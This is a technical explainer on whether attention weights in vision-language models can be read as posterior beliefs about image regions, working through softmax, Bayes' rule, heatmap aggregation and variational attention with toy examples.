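# Whether attention in vision-language models can be read as a posterior belief about image regions

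## How vision-language models attend to images, and what Bayes' rule requires

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. Suppose a user gives a VLM a street photograph and asks what colour the car is, and the model answers "red". A researcher can then overlay the model's attention weights, the numbers that set how much one part of the input draws on another, on the photograph as a heatmap. If the heatmap is brightest over the car, does that show what the model believes about where the answer lies?

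Some researchers interpret attention weights as a posterior distribution over image regions, in which each weight is the probability that its region is the one that matters, given the question and the image. Their mathematical reason is that the weights are positive and sum to one, like the probabilities of a set of exclusive alternatives. That isn't enough to justify the interpretation, because the shares of a household budget are also positive and sum to one, and nobody takes them for beliefs.

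Real cases are also less simple than one car in a street. *Look at Where You Think* (Wang, Wu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a kite in a 4K photograph, which the language model receives as about 8,100 pieces. The kite covers only a few of them.

### From pixels to attention weights

The language model inside a VLM works on a sequence of vectors called tokens, normally one for each word or part of a word. To turn an image into such a sequence, a separate network called a vision encoder first cuts the image into a grid of square patches and computes a vector for each. For example, an image 224 pixels on a side, with patches 14 pixels on a side, yields (224/14)² = 256 tokens, as Dai, Lee and colleagues (2024) calculate in *NVLM*. An adapter then converts these vectors to the format of the language model's word vectors, and the converted vectors are the image tokens. In LLaVA, the open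 VLM that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, the adapter is a single matrix multiplication. The adapter in Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, compresses each 2×2 block of visual features into one token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), so a heatmap over its image tokens cannot be finer than that block.

*Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) explains that heatmaps are possible because each image token stays linked to one place in the image. The link is imperfect because the encoder processes all the patches jointly, so the vector at a car's position may also carry information about the road beside it. This mixing seems tolerable in at least one model. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B only the tokens inside the box around the relevant evidence, it answered 60.7% of questions correctly, compared with 60.1% with the full image and 38.0% with an equal area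 of other tokens.

Tokens exchange information through attention, in the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave it. Learned matrices turn each token's vector into three more vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token it may read from (multiply matching components, then add). It divides each result by √d, where d is the number of components, and applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. For all tokens at once:

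softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The weights are positive because powers of e are positive, and they sum to one because of the final division. The dot products are divided by √d because they tend to grow with d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large ones push the softmax into a range where the training signal almost vanishes.

The running example is an image with four regions, sky, tree, car and road, with one token each and d = 4. The token that reads from them has the query (2, 1, 0, 1). The keys are (0, 0, 1, 0) for the sky, (0, 1, 0, 1) for the tree, (2, 1, 0, 1) for the car and (1, 0, 0, 0) for the road. The dot products are 0, 2, 6 and 2, and dividing by √4 = 2 gives scores of 0, 1, 3 and 1. The exponentials of the scores are 1, 2.72, 20.09 and 2.72, which add up to 26.52. Dividing each by this total gives weights of 0.04, 0.10, 0.76 and 0.10. The car gets about three quarters of the attention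 because its key has the largest dot product with the query. None of these steps uses the probability that the answer lies in the car region.

The weight alone also doesn't determine how much the car contributes. The model multiplies 0.76 by the car's value vector, so if that vector were close to zero, the car would contribute very little despite its large weight.

### Two architectures

VLMs differ in which tokens compete for the same attention. In cross-attention models, dedicated layers take queries from the text tokens and keys and values from the image. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) popularised this design, and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision also uses it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a cross-attention layer after every fourth ordinary layer. In decoder-only models, such as LLaVA and the Qwen-VL family, the image tokens sit in the same sequence as the words.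 *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) explains that a cross-attention layer applies softmax to the image tokens alone, while a decoder-only model applies one softmax to image and text tokens together. The paper calls the decoder-only approach dominant.

Cross-attention weights over the image sum to one without any adjustment, as a posterior would, but this supports the posterior reading less than it seems to. Flamingo condenses the image into 64 tokens, each of which can contain information from the whole image, so a weight on one token can't be assigned to a fixed place in a heatmap. Flamingo also multiplies the output of each new layer by a learned gate that starts at zero, so at the start of training the weights over the image sum to one even though the image has no effect on the text. *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (2025) found that the same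 image tokens in Llama 3.2 Vision kept receiving attention regardless of the text query.

In a decoder-only model, the image shares attention with the text. If we add two text tokens to the four-region example, one at the start of the prompt with a score of 5 and the word "colour" with a score of 2, the total of the exponentials rises from 26.52 to 182.32. The car's weight drops from 0.76 to 0.11, and the whole image gets 15% of the attention. To make a heatmap, researchers usually divide the image weights by their sum, which restores the original 0.04, 0.10, 0.76 and 0.10. If the first token had a score of 8 instead, the image would get less than 1% of the attention, but the heatmap would be identical.

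This is true of any softmax, because the shared denominator cancels when image tokens are compared only with each other. Wang and colleagues use this property to study how a head distributes its attention within the image separately from how much attention it gives the image overall. Anyone who reads the map as a belief should also consider that overall amount.

Image tokens can receive a small share of attention. In a 32-layer model, *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024) found that the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the input, took 85% of all attention beyond the second layer. *Look on Demand* (2026) measured LLaVA-1.6-7B as it produced its first output token. Image tokens far outnumbered text tokens but received more total attention only in the early layers. *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* (2026) also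 reports that attention to image tokens falls sharply with depth in tasks that require understanding an image. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a different trend for LLaVA-1.5-7B in *Seeing but Not Believing*. They found that image tokens always get less attention each than text tokens, but relatively more in deeper layers. They count attention per token and the others count totals, but this cannot explain the disagreement, because the two measures differ only by a constant factor for a fixed prompt. The disagreement might come from differences in the models, the questions or the token whose attention was measured.

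### From thousands of weight vectors to one map

Each layer of a VLM computes attention in several heads, which are parallel copies of the operation with their own learned matrices. *VL-InterpreT* (Aflalo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) stores the results in an array with one entry for every combination of layer, head, reading token and token read, and draws a heatmap for the head and word the user picks. Qwen3.5-4B has 128 softmax heads, so with the kite photograph each generated token has 128 weight vectors, which together contain over a million weights on the image. Producing a single attention map therefore requires deciding how to select or combine these weights.

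Researchers must choose which token's attention to the image to measure. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, use the last token of the input text, on the grounds that it has gathered the context of the whole sentence. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) averages attention over the output tokens. The choice can change the result. Wang and colleagues found that when Qwen3.5-4B reasons in writing before it answers, selected heads split their attention between the relevant object and an equally large piece of background by about 0.75 to 0.25 at the words that state a visual fact, but 0.50 to 0.50 at the final answer token. By then the written reasoning already contains the visual information required for the answer, so a heatmap drawn at the answer token would miss the step at which the model used the image.

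The choice of layers and heads matters as much. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) averages attention over all heads, then over all layers. Kang and colleagues found such averages sparse and noisy in LLaVA-1.5-7B, while three well-chosen heads were enough to locate an object from its description. Most heads place little weight on the image. Liu and colleagues average the heads within each layer, then keep the 10% of layers whose attention best separates evidence patches from other patches, as measured on about 100 images with human-drawn boxes.

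Then there is the method of combination. The mean of several distributions is itself a distribution. The maximum, which keeps the highest weight that any head gives a region, is not one until somebody rescales it. Even with the plain mean, the order of operations can move the peak. Suppose head A gives the image 10% of its attention, mostly on the car, and head B gives it 90%, mostly on the sky:

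| Map | Sky | Tree | Car | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, rescaled over the image | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Head B, rescaled over the image | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Rescale each head, then take the mean | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Take the mean first, then rescale | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Rescale each head, take the maximum, rescale again | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.06 |

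The same two heads can yield either a map that peaks on the car or one that peaks on the sky. An attention sink is a token that draws much attention although its content is irrelevant to the question. If the sky token is a sink, the second map mostly shows the sink.

None of these recipes accounts for how layers build on one another. By the twentieth layer, the token at the car's position already contains information from other tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout, which is meant to trace the weights back to the input. In the version described in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), each layer's head-averaged matrix Ā becomes 0.5Ā + 0.5I, where the identity matrix I represents the residual connection, which carries each token's vector forward unchanged. Rollout multiplies these matrices through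 all the layers.

In a two-layer example, the car token in the first layer gives 0.8 of its attention to the tree token and 0.2 to itself, while the text token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the text token attends only to the car token, so a map of that layer puts all the weight on the car. Rollout, which weights attention and the residual connection equally, gives the tree 0.2, the car 0.3 and the text token 0.5. After rescaling to the image tokens alone, the tree has 40% of the weight. This is arguably closer to the path the information took, but the equal weighting is a convention, and the method leaves out the value vectors. The rollout map is also the same whichever answer the model ranks highest, so it cannot explain why the model answered "red" rather than "blue".

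In some recent models, only some layers have attention weights. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-4B lists 32 layers, of which 8 use softmax attention. The other 24 are Gated DeltaNet layers, which compress the context into a fixed-size state and, as *TokenGate* (2026) points out for a smaller model in the same family, have no attention weights. *Just MLPs* (2026) treats that state as a second route by which the image affects later text, and attention maps cannot show this route.

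### Bayes' rule on four regions

For a map to be a posterior, there has to be something unknown that it is a posterior about. Let the hidden variable R be the region that holds the evidence for the answer, and let E be the evidence about R, here the wording of the question. Bayes' rule is

p(R | E) = p(R) · p(E | R) / p(E)

The prior p(R) is the probability that region R is the relevant one before considering E. The likelihood p(E | R) is the probability of E if R is the relevant region. The denominator p(E) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all regions, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities sum to one.

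In the toy image the sky covers 40% of the area and the other regions 20% each, and a reasonable prior might follow area. For the likelihood, ask how probable it is that a question would mention a car if it were really about the sky, the tree, the car or the road:

| Region | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Tree | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
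| Car | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Road | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The likelihoods need not sum to one, since they are probabilities of the same question under different assumptions. Bayes' rule determines how the probabilities of the regions change. Before the question, the sky was twice as probable as the car. The question is 16 times as probable if the car is the relevant region, so afterwards the car is eight times as probable as the sky. If the prior had made the two equal, the car would be 16 times as probable. Weights that do not shift in this way when the prior or the evidence changes are not a posterior, even if they look sensible on one photograph.

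The last two columns resemble the softmax calculation, which divides positive quantities by their total. The argument that attention is a posterior starts from this resemblance, with the exponential of each score taking the place of the prior times the likelihood. But a heatmap comes with no stated hidden variable, prior or evidence, and the claim has no definite meaning until someone specifies all three.

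Two further quantities help to compare such distributions. Entropy measures how spread out one is: H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Four equally probable regions have an entropy of 2 bits, the prior above has 1.92 and the posterior 1.28. If all the probability sat on one region, the entropy would be zero. Entropy takes no account of location, though. A map with 0.73 on the sky and 0.09 on each of the others also has 1.28 bits, so a concentrated map may be concentrated in the wrong place. (Kang and colleagues use a "spatial entropy" that is a different quantity. It depends on the sizes of the connected patches of above-average attention.)

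KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), measures how far distribution p is from distribution q. It is zero only when the two are equal, and swapping them generally changes its value. The divergence from the posterior p to the prior q is 0.95 bits, which measures how much the question changed the belief about the regions. The divergence from the posterior to the attention weights in the first example, 0.04, 0.10, 0.76 and 0.10, is only about 0.04 bits. The posterior and the weights are this close because the numbers were made up for illustration. With a real model, a researcher can compute the weights exactly but has to get the posterior from another source.

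### Plausible maps and faithful maps

The attention map over the car is plausible to people because it highlights the region where they would have looked themselves. A faithful map identifies what actually determined the output, and a map can have either property without the other. If the model answers "red" because that is a common answer to questions about sports cars, and its attention to the car has no effect on the answer, the map is plausible but unfaithful. If the answer instead came from the word "red" on a dealer's sign at the edge of the photograph, a faithful map would highlight the sign, and most people would think the map was wrong.

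Some methods select for plausibility from the start. Liu and colleagues choose layers by their agreement with human-drawn boxes, and Wang and colleagues rank heads in a similar way. This is a fair way to find heads that locate things, but a good match between the resulting map and human judgement is then partly due to the selection. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead weights each head and text token by its estimated importance for the model's output before adding up the maps.

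Testing whether a map is faithful requires an intervention. *AnswerMap* (2026) argues that an attention weight records how much the model read from a position but is not directly tied to the final answer. Its deletion test greys out the regions with the highest values, repeats the question, and checks whether the answer changes more often than when a random region of the same size is greyed out.

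Passing the test would not show that a map is a posterior, because the test uses only the ranking of the regions, and many maps share a ranking. In the four-region example, squaring the weights and rescaling them raises the car's weight from 0.76 to 0.96 without changing the order of the regions. Deleting the top region gives the same result for both maps, but at most one of them can be the correct posterior.

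## Theory: when attention weights equal a posterior

Any set of positive weights that sum to one is a posterior for some prior and some likelihood. If α_i is the attention weight on region i and π_i is any positive prior, we can define the likelihood of region i as α_i/π_i. Prior times likelihood is then α_i, so Bayes' rule returns the weights unchanged.

The weights in the street photograph are 0.04 for the sky, 0.10 for the tree, 0.76 for the car and 0.10 for the road. If the four regions were equally probable beforehand, the question must be 19 times as probable when the car is the relevant region as when the sky is. If the prior follows area, with 0.40 on the sky and 0.20 on each of the others, the ratio must be 38. If the prior puts 0.91 on the sky and 0.03 on each of the others, the ratio must be about 576. All three priors fit the same heatmap, so nobody can recover the prior from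 it.

Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, gives the equivalent statement for softmax. If each score equals the log prior plus the log likelihood, up to a constant shared by all candidates, softmax computes Bayes' rule exactly. But the weights depend only on the sum, so they can't be used to separate the prior's contribution from the likelihood's.

Collecting weights for many questions about the same image adds a constraint but doesn't remove this freedom. Suppose users ask only two questions about the photograph, equally often. One gives the weights above, and the other, about the weather, gives 0.76 to the sky, 0.04 to the car and 0.10 each to the tree and the road. Posteriors must average out to the prior, so the prior has to be 0.40 each for the car and the sky and 0.10 each for the tree and the road. Such a prior always exists, whatever the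 weights are. But a prior chosen in advance to follow area would be wrong here, because it would give the tree 0.20. Researchers therefore have to fix the hidden variable, prior and likelihood without looking at the weights, and then compare the resulting posterior with the weights.

*Structured Attention Networks* (2017), for example, skips this step by defining attention as a distribution p(z | x, q) over a hidden selection z, given the input x and the query q. Chedid calls this kind of reading a direct conditional model, which specifies the probabilities of the sources without needing to explain how the query arose. This is legitimate, but it can't be evidence that attention performs Bayesian inference, because the weights are probabilities by definition.

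### The exact case: a mixture of Gaussians

There is a model in which the weights follow from Bayes' rule, and several papers have derived versions of it. Its hidden variable J is the key that produced the query. The model first picks a key k_i with prior probability π_i, then draws the query q from a Gaussian distribution centred on that key, with the same variance σ² in every direction. Queries close to a key are therefore more probable under that key:

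p(q | J = i) ∝ exp(−‖q − k_i‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, and ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every key". The squared distance expands to ‖q‖² + ‖k_i‖² − 2q·k_i. The term ‖q‖² is the same for every key, so it cancels, and Bayes' rule gives

p(J = i | q) ∝ π_i · exp(−‖k_i‖² / 2σ²) · exp(q·k_i / σ²)

With σ² = √d, the last factor is exactly what softmax attention computes before it divides by the total. The middle factor is a penalty on long keys, which attention does not have. To get rid of it, the prior has to cancel it:

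π_i ∝ exp(‖k_i‖² / 2√d)

With this prior, the posterior over keys equals the attention weights for any query and any set of keys. The prior is uniform only if all the keys have the same length.

The keys in the four-region example do not. With d = 4 and variance 2, the calculation is as follows, with likelihoods relative to the car's:

| Region | Squared key length | Required prior | Likelihood | Posterior = attention | Posterior with a uniform prior |
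|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 1 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Tree | 2 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Car | 6 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Road | 1 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

To read the car's 0.76 as a posterior, we have to accept that the car had a prior probability of 0.52 because its key is long. With a uniform prior, the car's posterior would be only 0.50, and the road would rank above the tree, whereas attention gives them equal weight. The derivation doesn't explain why the length of a key should measure how often a region holds the answer. Ding, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Attention that does not Explain Away*, say only that longer keys intuitively carry more information.

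In a decoder-only model that places the image before the question, a common arrangement, the prior at least does not depend on the evidence, which here is the question. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the image keys contain no information about the question. If the question comes first, the keys in later layers may already reflect it, and the supposed prior would then depend on the evidence.

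A more serious problem is that the same network is compatible with many such priors. Doubling every query and halving every key leaves all the dot products, attention weights and outputs unchanged, but it shortens the keys, which lowers the car's required prior from 0.52 to 0.31. Subtracting 2 from the first component of every key lowers all the dot products with this query by 4, so the weights again stay the same, but the required prior then peaks on the tree, at 0.41, and the car has 0.15. So even someone who accepts the Gaussian model can't determine a VLM's prior belief about the image, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of units and origin for the keys.

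### Who derived what

Ding and colleagues derived the mixture reading for attention without the division by √d, using a variance of 1. They note that the learned query and key matrices can absorb any other variance. They also call the direction of inference non-standard. Statisticians usually fit the centres of a mixture to data, while here the centres (the keys) are given and the attention update moves a data point (the query) towards them.

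When the keys are the centres of a mixture and the queries are the data, some centres can be left without any data. In a one-layer, one-head model for visual question answering, Ding and colleagues found that a large proportion of the input tokens received almost no attention, less than 10⁻⁸ summed over all the tokens that could attend to them. They proposed the reverse model, in which the queries are the centres and the keys are the data. Its formula normalises each key's weights over the queries before normalising each query's weights over the keys. The dot products and the Gaussian assumption stay the same but the weights change, so "the posterior" over queries and keys depends on which of the two is assumed to have generated the other.

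Gabbur, Bilkhu and Movellan (2021), in *Probabilistic Attention for Interactive Segmentation*, model queries and values together. Each memory unit, such as a pixel, generates a query near its key and an output near its value. In the general model, a unit's weight is its posterior probability given the query and the current estimate of the output. Standard attention is the special case in which a unit's prior probability grows with the lengths of its key and value vectors, and the output is so noisy that it carries no information about which unit produced it.

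*Improving Transformers with Probabilistic Attention Keys* (2021) derives the same weights by assuming a uniform prior and queries and keys of standard length. It justifies the second assumption by noting that many applications normalise these vectors. It also acknowledges that the Gaussian assumption can be quite strong, since the queries belonging to a key might have a distribution that is skewed or has several peaks, and it then replaces each key with its own mixture. Chedid's 2026 proposition covers keys of any length, and Chedid credits Gabbur and colleagues for the length-dependent prior.

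Other papers reach related results from different assumptions. *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes* (2026) assumes that an observed vector is a noisy copy of an unknown member of a finite set of points. The best estimate of that unknown point is then a weighted average of all the points in the set, with weights that fall off with distance from the observed vector as in the Gaussian formula. *An Analysis of Attention via the Lens of Exchangeability* (2022) obtains only an approximate match. It shows that as the sequence becomes infinitely long, softmax attention has the same limit as another form of attention that does capture a latent posterior.

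Singh and Buckley (2023), in *Attention*, don't use Gaussians. Their hidden variable is the connection from a query to one of the keys. Every connection has the same prior probability, whatever the lengths of the keys, and the dot product measures how well the query and key fit. This gives the same softmax weights as the Gaussian model. In the toy image, the car's prior is 0.25 in their model and 0.52 in the Gaussian one. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the fit between query and key in their model is an unnormalised score and not a likelihood. Still, both are reasonable probabilistic models, and they produce identical attention weights from different combinations of prior and evidence.

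### Which key, not which region

Even if the Gaussian model holds in full, it gives a posterior over J, the key that produced the query. Reading attention as a belief about image regions requires a posterior over R, the region that holds the evidence for the answer. None of the derivations connects J to R.

A real VLM computes the query by multiplying a text token's vector by a learned matrix, so the assumption that a key produced the query is false. Statistical models with false assumptions are often still useful, but there is usually something to check them against. For example, a biopsy can show that a doctor's posterior over diseases was wrong. No observation could show that the query came from the tree's key and that the 0.76 on the car was a mistake. A posterior over R, however, can be checked by looking at the photograph to see where the car is.

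J and R could still correspond if training shaped a head's keys and queries so that a region's key is close to the query exactly when the region is relevant to the question. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between heads. A head that tracks the previous word or mostly reads from an attention sink fits the Gaussian model as perfectly as a head that finds cars.

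The 128 softmax heads of Qwen3.5-4B therefore have 128 posteriors, each over its own J. Chedid notes that treating several heads' outputs as a single posterior mean requires a joint model of all of them, with the same evidence for each. One can average the maps without such a model, but the result is a mixture of beliefs about different things.

Rescaling the weights over the image, by contrast, has a clear interpretation. In a decoder-only model, J ranges over text tokens as well as image tokens, and dividing each image token's weight by the image's total weight gives the posterior conditional on the source being an image token. When the image receives less than 1% of the attention, that condition has a probability below 1% under the model.

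*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) places the Bayesian step somewhere else entirely. In its construction, the attention softmax is a lookup table: the dot product peaks at the right neighbour, and the head fetches that neighbour's belief. The inference happens afterwards, in the feed-forward network, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. There, two beliefs m₀ and m₁ combine into

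m₀m₁ / (m₀m₁ + (1 − m₀)(1 − m₁))

so that 0.8 and 0.7 give about 0.90. The attention weight on the fetched neighbour is close to 1 whether its belief is 0.8 or 0.5, so the weight contains no information about how uncertain the network is. This is a construction, and it doesn't show that trained VLMs work this way. It does show that a transformer could do exact Bayesian inference while its attention maps were not posteriors over anything of interest.

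### Three different posteriors

Papers on Bayesian attention also differ in what they place a distribution over. Reading attention as belief means treating the weights as a posterior over image regions, which for the toy image is a set of four probabilities.

*Bayesian Attention Modules* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead treats the entire set of attention weights W as unknown. It defines a prior p(W) and a likelihood p(y | x, W), the probability of the output y given the input x and those weights. A posterior over W determines, for example, how much more probable the weights (0.04, 0.10, 0.76, 0.10) are than the weights (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10). Here 0.76 is a possible value of one weight, and the probability of that value is a separate number. The paper shows that its model becomes ordinary attention when the variance of the distribution over W shrinks to zero. Ordinary attention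 then corresponds to complete certainty about W, even if the weights are spread evenly over the image.

Fan and colleagues use a prior that depends only on the keys. The idea came from image captioning, where some parts of a picture seem more important than others before the caption has begun. The key-length prior in the Gaussian case would have to mean something similar, but Fan and colleagues included theirs deliberately. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) also works with a posterior over the attention matrix, obtained by passing a posterior over the scores through the softmax.

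A posterior over model parameters is also different from a posterior over image regions. *Diffusion Instruction Tuning* (2025) trains VLMs to imitate the attention of an image generator. It derives its training objective from a posterior over parameters, but also refers to an "optimal posterior attention distribution" over the image. Even if that derivation is valid for the parameters, it doesn't make the attention weights a posterior over regions.

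Vision scientists modelled attention as a posterior over locations well before VLMs existed. *What and where* (Chikkerur, Serre and colleagues, 2010) models human attention with an explicit variable L for an object's location and scale. The prior P(L) reflects where such objects tend to appear in a scene, and modellers can set it by hand or learn it from examples. The likelihood comes from feature detectors, which respond to shapes in the image. When someone searches for a car, the model raises the prior probability of car-like features. It then multiplies P(L) by the evidence for each feature at or near L, and normalises. The resulting posterior P(L | I), where I is the image, serves as a saliency map, which shows how much each place stands out.

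Chikkerur and colleagues assume that the visual system handles one object at a time, that an object's identity is independent of its location, and that its features are independent once both are known. These strong assumptions let them change the prior without changing the feature detectors and work out how the posterior should respond. They report that the model predicts human eye fixations well. A VLM, by contrast, has no separate setting for the prior P(L), because training adjusts queries and keys together.

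In their theory, directing spatial attention to a location means concentrating the prior there, and the final map is the posterior. Someone who applies this use of "attention" to VLMs could interpret attention weights as priors as easily as posteriors.

### Before and after the answer

That conclusion is right with respect to the answer. *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two distributions over the hidden variable. The prior depends on the input and the query, and is available before the model has produced any output. The posterior also depends on the output.

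Suppose a photograph shows a car, a van, a shop sign and a stretch of road, and the user asks what colour the vehicle is. Before the model answers, its attention weights on these four regions are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, respectively. The car looks blue and the van looks red, and the model answers "red". The probability of that answer would be 0.1 if the model relied on the car, 0.8 if it relied on the van, 0.2 if it relied on the sign and 0.1 if it relied on the road.

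| Region | Weight before the answer | Probability of "red" | Product | Posterior after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.15 |
| Van | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.240 | 0.74 |
| Sign | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.030 | 0.09 |
| Road | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

A heatmap of the weights peaks on the car, but given the answer "red", the evidence most probably came from the van. Both columns are legitimate beliefs, because the weights can be a posterior with respect to the question and still be a prior with respect to the answer. The heatmap shows the first column, so it doesn't give the last column to a user who wants to know why the model said "red".

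The attention weights and the posterior given the answer agree when the answer is equally probable under every region, or when one region already had nearly all the weight. They differ most when attention is split between regions that support different answers, which is also when an explanation would be most useful.

In *Posterior Attention Models for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, Shankar and Sarawagi (2019) built translation models that compute a posterior conditioned on the output and pass it to the next step. A standard VLM does not do this. After it writes "red", it can attend to that word when producing the next one, but the new attention weights need not provide a revised estimate of which image region "red" came from.

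### Averaging values and averaging predictions

The table used the probability of "red" given each region alone, which an ordinary VLM never computes. A Bayesian who is unsure which region matters would make one prediction per region and average the predictions using the weights, which here gives 0.05 + 0.24 + 0.03 + 0.005 = 0.325. Attention instead averages the value vectors first, and the rest of the network makes a single prediction from the result.

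The order matters because the later computation is not linear. Suppose each region's value is the log-odds of "red", log(p/(1 − p)), which the network converts back to a probability at the end. The four values are −2.20, 1.39, −1.39 and −2.20, and their weighted average is −1.00, which corresponds to a probability of 0.27 instead of 0.325. The gap can be much larger. With equal weights on two regions whose log-odds are 6 and −2, averaging the predictions gives 0.56, while averaging the values gives 0.88, even though the probability of "red" is only 0.12 for one of the two equally likely regions.

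Deng and colleagues proved that the gap cannot exceed a bound set by how sharply the prediction curves as the weights change. The gap disappears when a single region has all the weight. Chedid notes that it also disappears if each value vector is already a full distribution over the next token and no further processing follows. Networks with dozens of layers do not meet this second condition. In practice, Deng and colleagues found that averaging first is a very good approximation and that the weights often become sharper with training, which would narrow the gap.

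Chedid also proves that if the attention weights are the correct posterior over sources, and each source's value vector is the mean of the information it supplies, then the attention output estimates that information with the smallest possible expected squared error. But this is optimal for estimating a vector inside the network, and that vector may have lost distinctions that matter for the next token. For example, averaging the value vectors for "red" and "blue" might produce a vector that represents neither.

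So attention weights could be a perfect posterior over regions without the model's answers being those of a Bayesian reasoner.

### Four predictions

The mathematics allows attention weights to be read as beliefs but doesn't prove that they are. Researchers can settle the question by checking whether the weights of trained VLMs behave as beliefs about the relevant region would. If they do, four things should be true of them.

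1. The weights change with the evidence as Bayes' rule says. If the word "red" favours the van over the car by four to one, and "on the left" independently does the same, a question with both should shift the odds by sixteen to one. Changing the prior should have an equally definite effect. This is the only one of the four that is specific to Bayes' rule, since any decent pointer to the right part of the image could satisfy the others.

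2. The weights fall on relevant regions. A strict version asks for calibration, agreement between stated probability and observed frequency: of all the regions that get a weight of 0.7, about 70% should contain the evidence. Merely putting the highest weight in the right place is a much weaker achievement.

3. The spread of the weights tracks uncertainty. Entropy should be high when several regions might be the relevant one and low when only one could be. One would then expect more errors when the map is diffuse, but this link is looser, because a model can know exactly where the sign is and be unable to read it.

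4. The answer depends on the regions that the weights favour. Even for a true posterior this needs a qualification. Chedid gives the example of two hypotheses with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 that predict a token with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.69. Moving weight between them hardly changes the prediction, however strongly the evidence favours one. In the same way, if the car and its reflection in a shop window are both red, hiding the car may leave the answer as it was. The prediction has force where the favoured region supports a different answer from the rest of the image.

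## Experiments with models trained to treat attention as a hidden variable

Researchers can also make the relevant region a hidden variable in the training objective, so that the attention weights are probabilities by design. Experiments with such models test whether training on answers alone can produce useful probabilities, and whether this approach improves the answers.

### Sampling one region

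*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) describes two versions of an early image-captioning model. An image network turns the photograph into a 14×14 grid of 196 vectors, and a recurrent network writes the caption word by word. Before each word, the model computes a softmax weight for every location. The soft version passes on the weighted average of the 196 vectors, as attention in a VLM does. The hard version draws one location at random according to the weights and passes on only that location's vector. In the hard version, a weight of 0.76 on the car literally means that the model uses the car's vector in 76% of draws.

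Ideally, training would maximise the log-probability of the human caption, summed over every possible sequence of locations. For a ten-word caption there are nearly 10²³ such sequences. Xu and colleagues therefore maximise a lower bound, which averages the log-probabilities instead of taking the log of the average:

Σ p(s | x) log p(y | x, s) ≤ log Σ p(s | x) p(y | x, s)

Here x is the image, y the caption and s the sequence of locations. The bound can be loose. In the earlier car and van example, averaging the predictions gave "red" a probability of 0.325, which has a natural log of −1.12, but the bound is −1.57.

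Training on the bound also does little to keep the attention weights calibrated. Suppose a type of question could refer to either the car or the van in an image. The right answer is "blue", the car's colour, in 60% of cases and "red", the van's, in the rest. When the model attends to only one vehicle, it gives that vehicle's colour a probability of 0.9 and the other colour 0.1. With these predictions fixed, the true likelihood is highest when the car has a weight of 0.625, close to 60%, but the bound is highest when the car has a weight of 1.

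Because sampling has no derivative, the training rule uses the caption's log-probability as a reward and makes locations more probable if they led to higher rewards than usual. This signal is noisy, so Xu and colleagues add a bonus for high entropy and, half the time, replace the sampled location with the weighted average. The final spread of the weights therefore depends partly on how large they made the bonus.

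On BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human captions in phrases of up to four words, hard attention beat soft attention on all three datasets: 21.3 to 19.5 on Flickr8k, 19.9 to 19.1 on Flickr30k and 25.0 to 24.3 on COCO. On METEOR, another measure of caption quality, soft attention scored higher on COCO, 23.90 to 23.04. The two versions differed in more than sampling, because the soft one also had a penalty that pushed it to give every part of the image equal attention over the whole caption. That penalty makes no sense if attention is a belief about where each word's evidence lies.

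Hard attention lost its advantage when Fan and colleagues ran both methods on COCO with a stronger captioning model. Soft attention scored 32.2 on BLEU-4, while hard attention scored 26.5. The researchers attribute the gap to hard attention's noisy training signal.

### A second distribution that uses the answer

Deng and colleagues tested whether the idea of a hidden region was at fault or only the way of training it. Their variational attention uses a tighter bound. With x for the image, q for the question, y for the correct answer and z for the region, it is

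log p(y | x, q) ≥ E_r[log p(y | x, q, z)] − KL(r(z | x, q, y) ‖ p(z | x, q))

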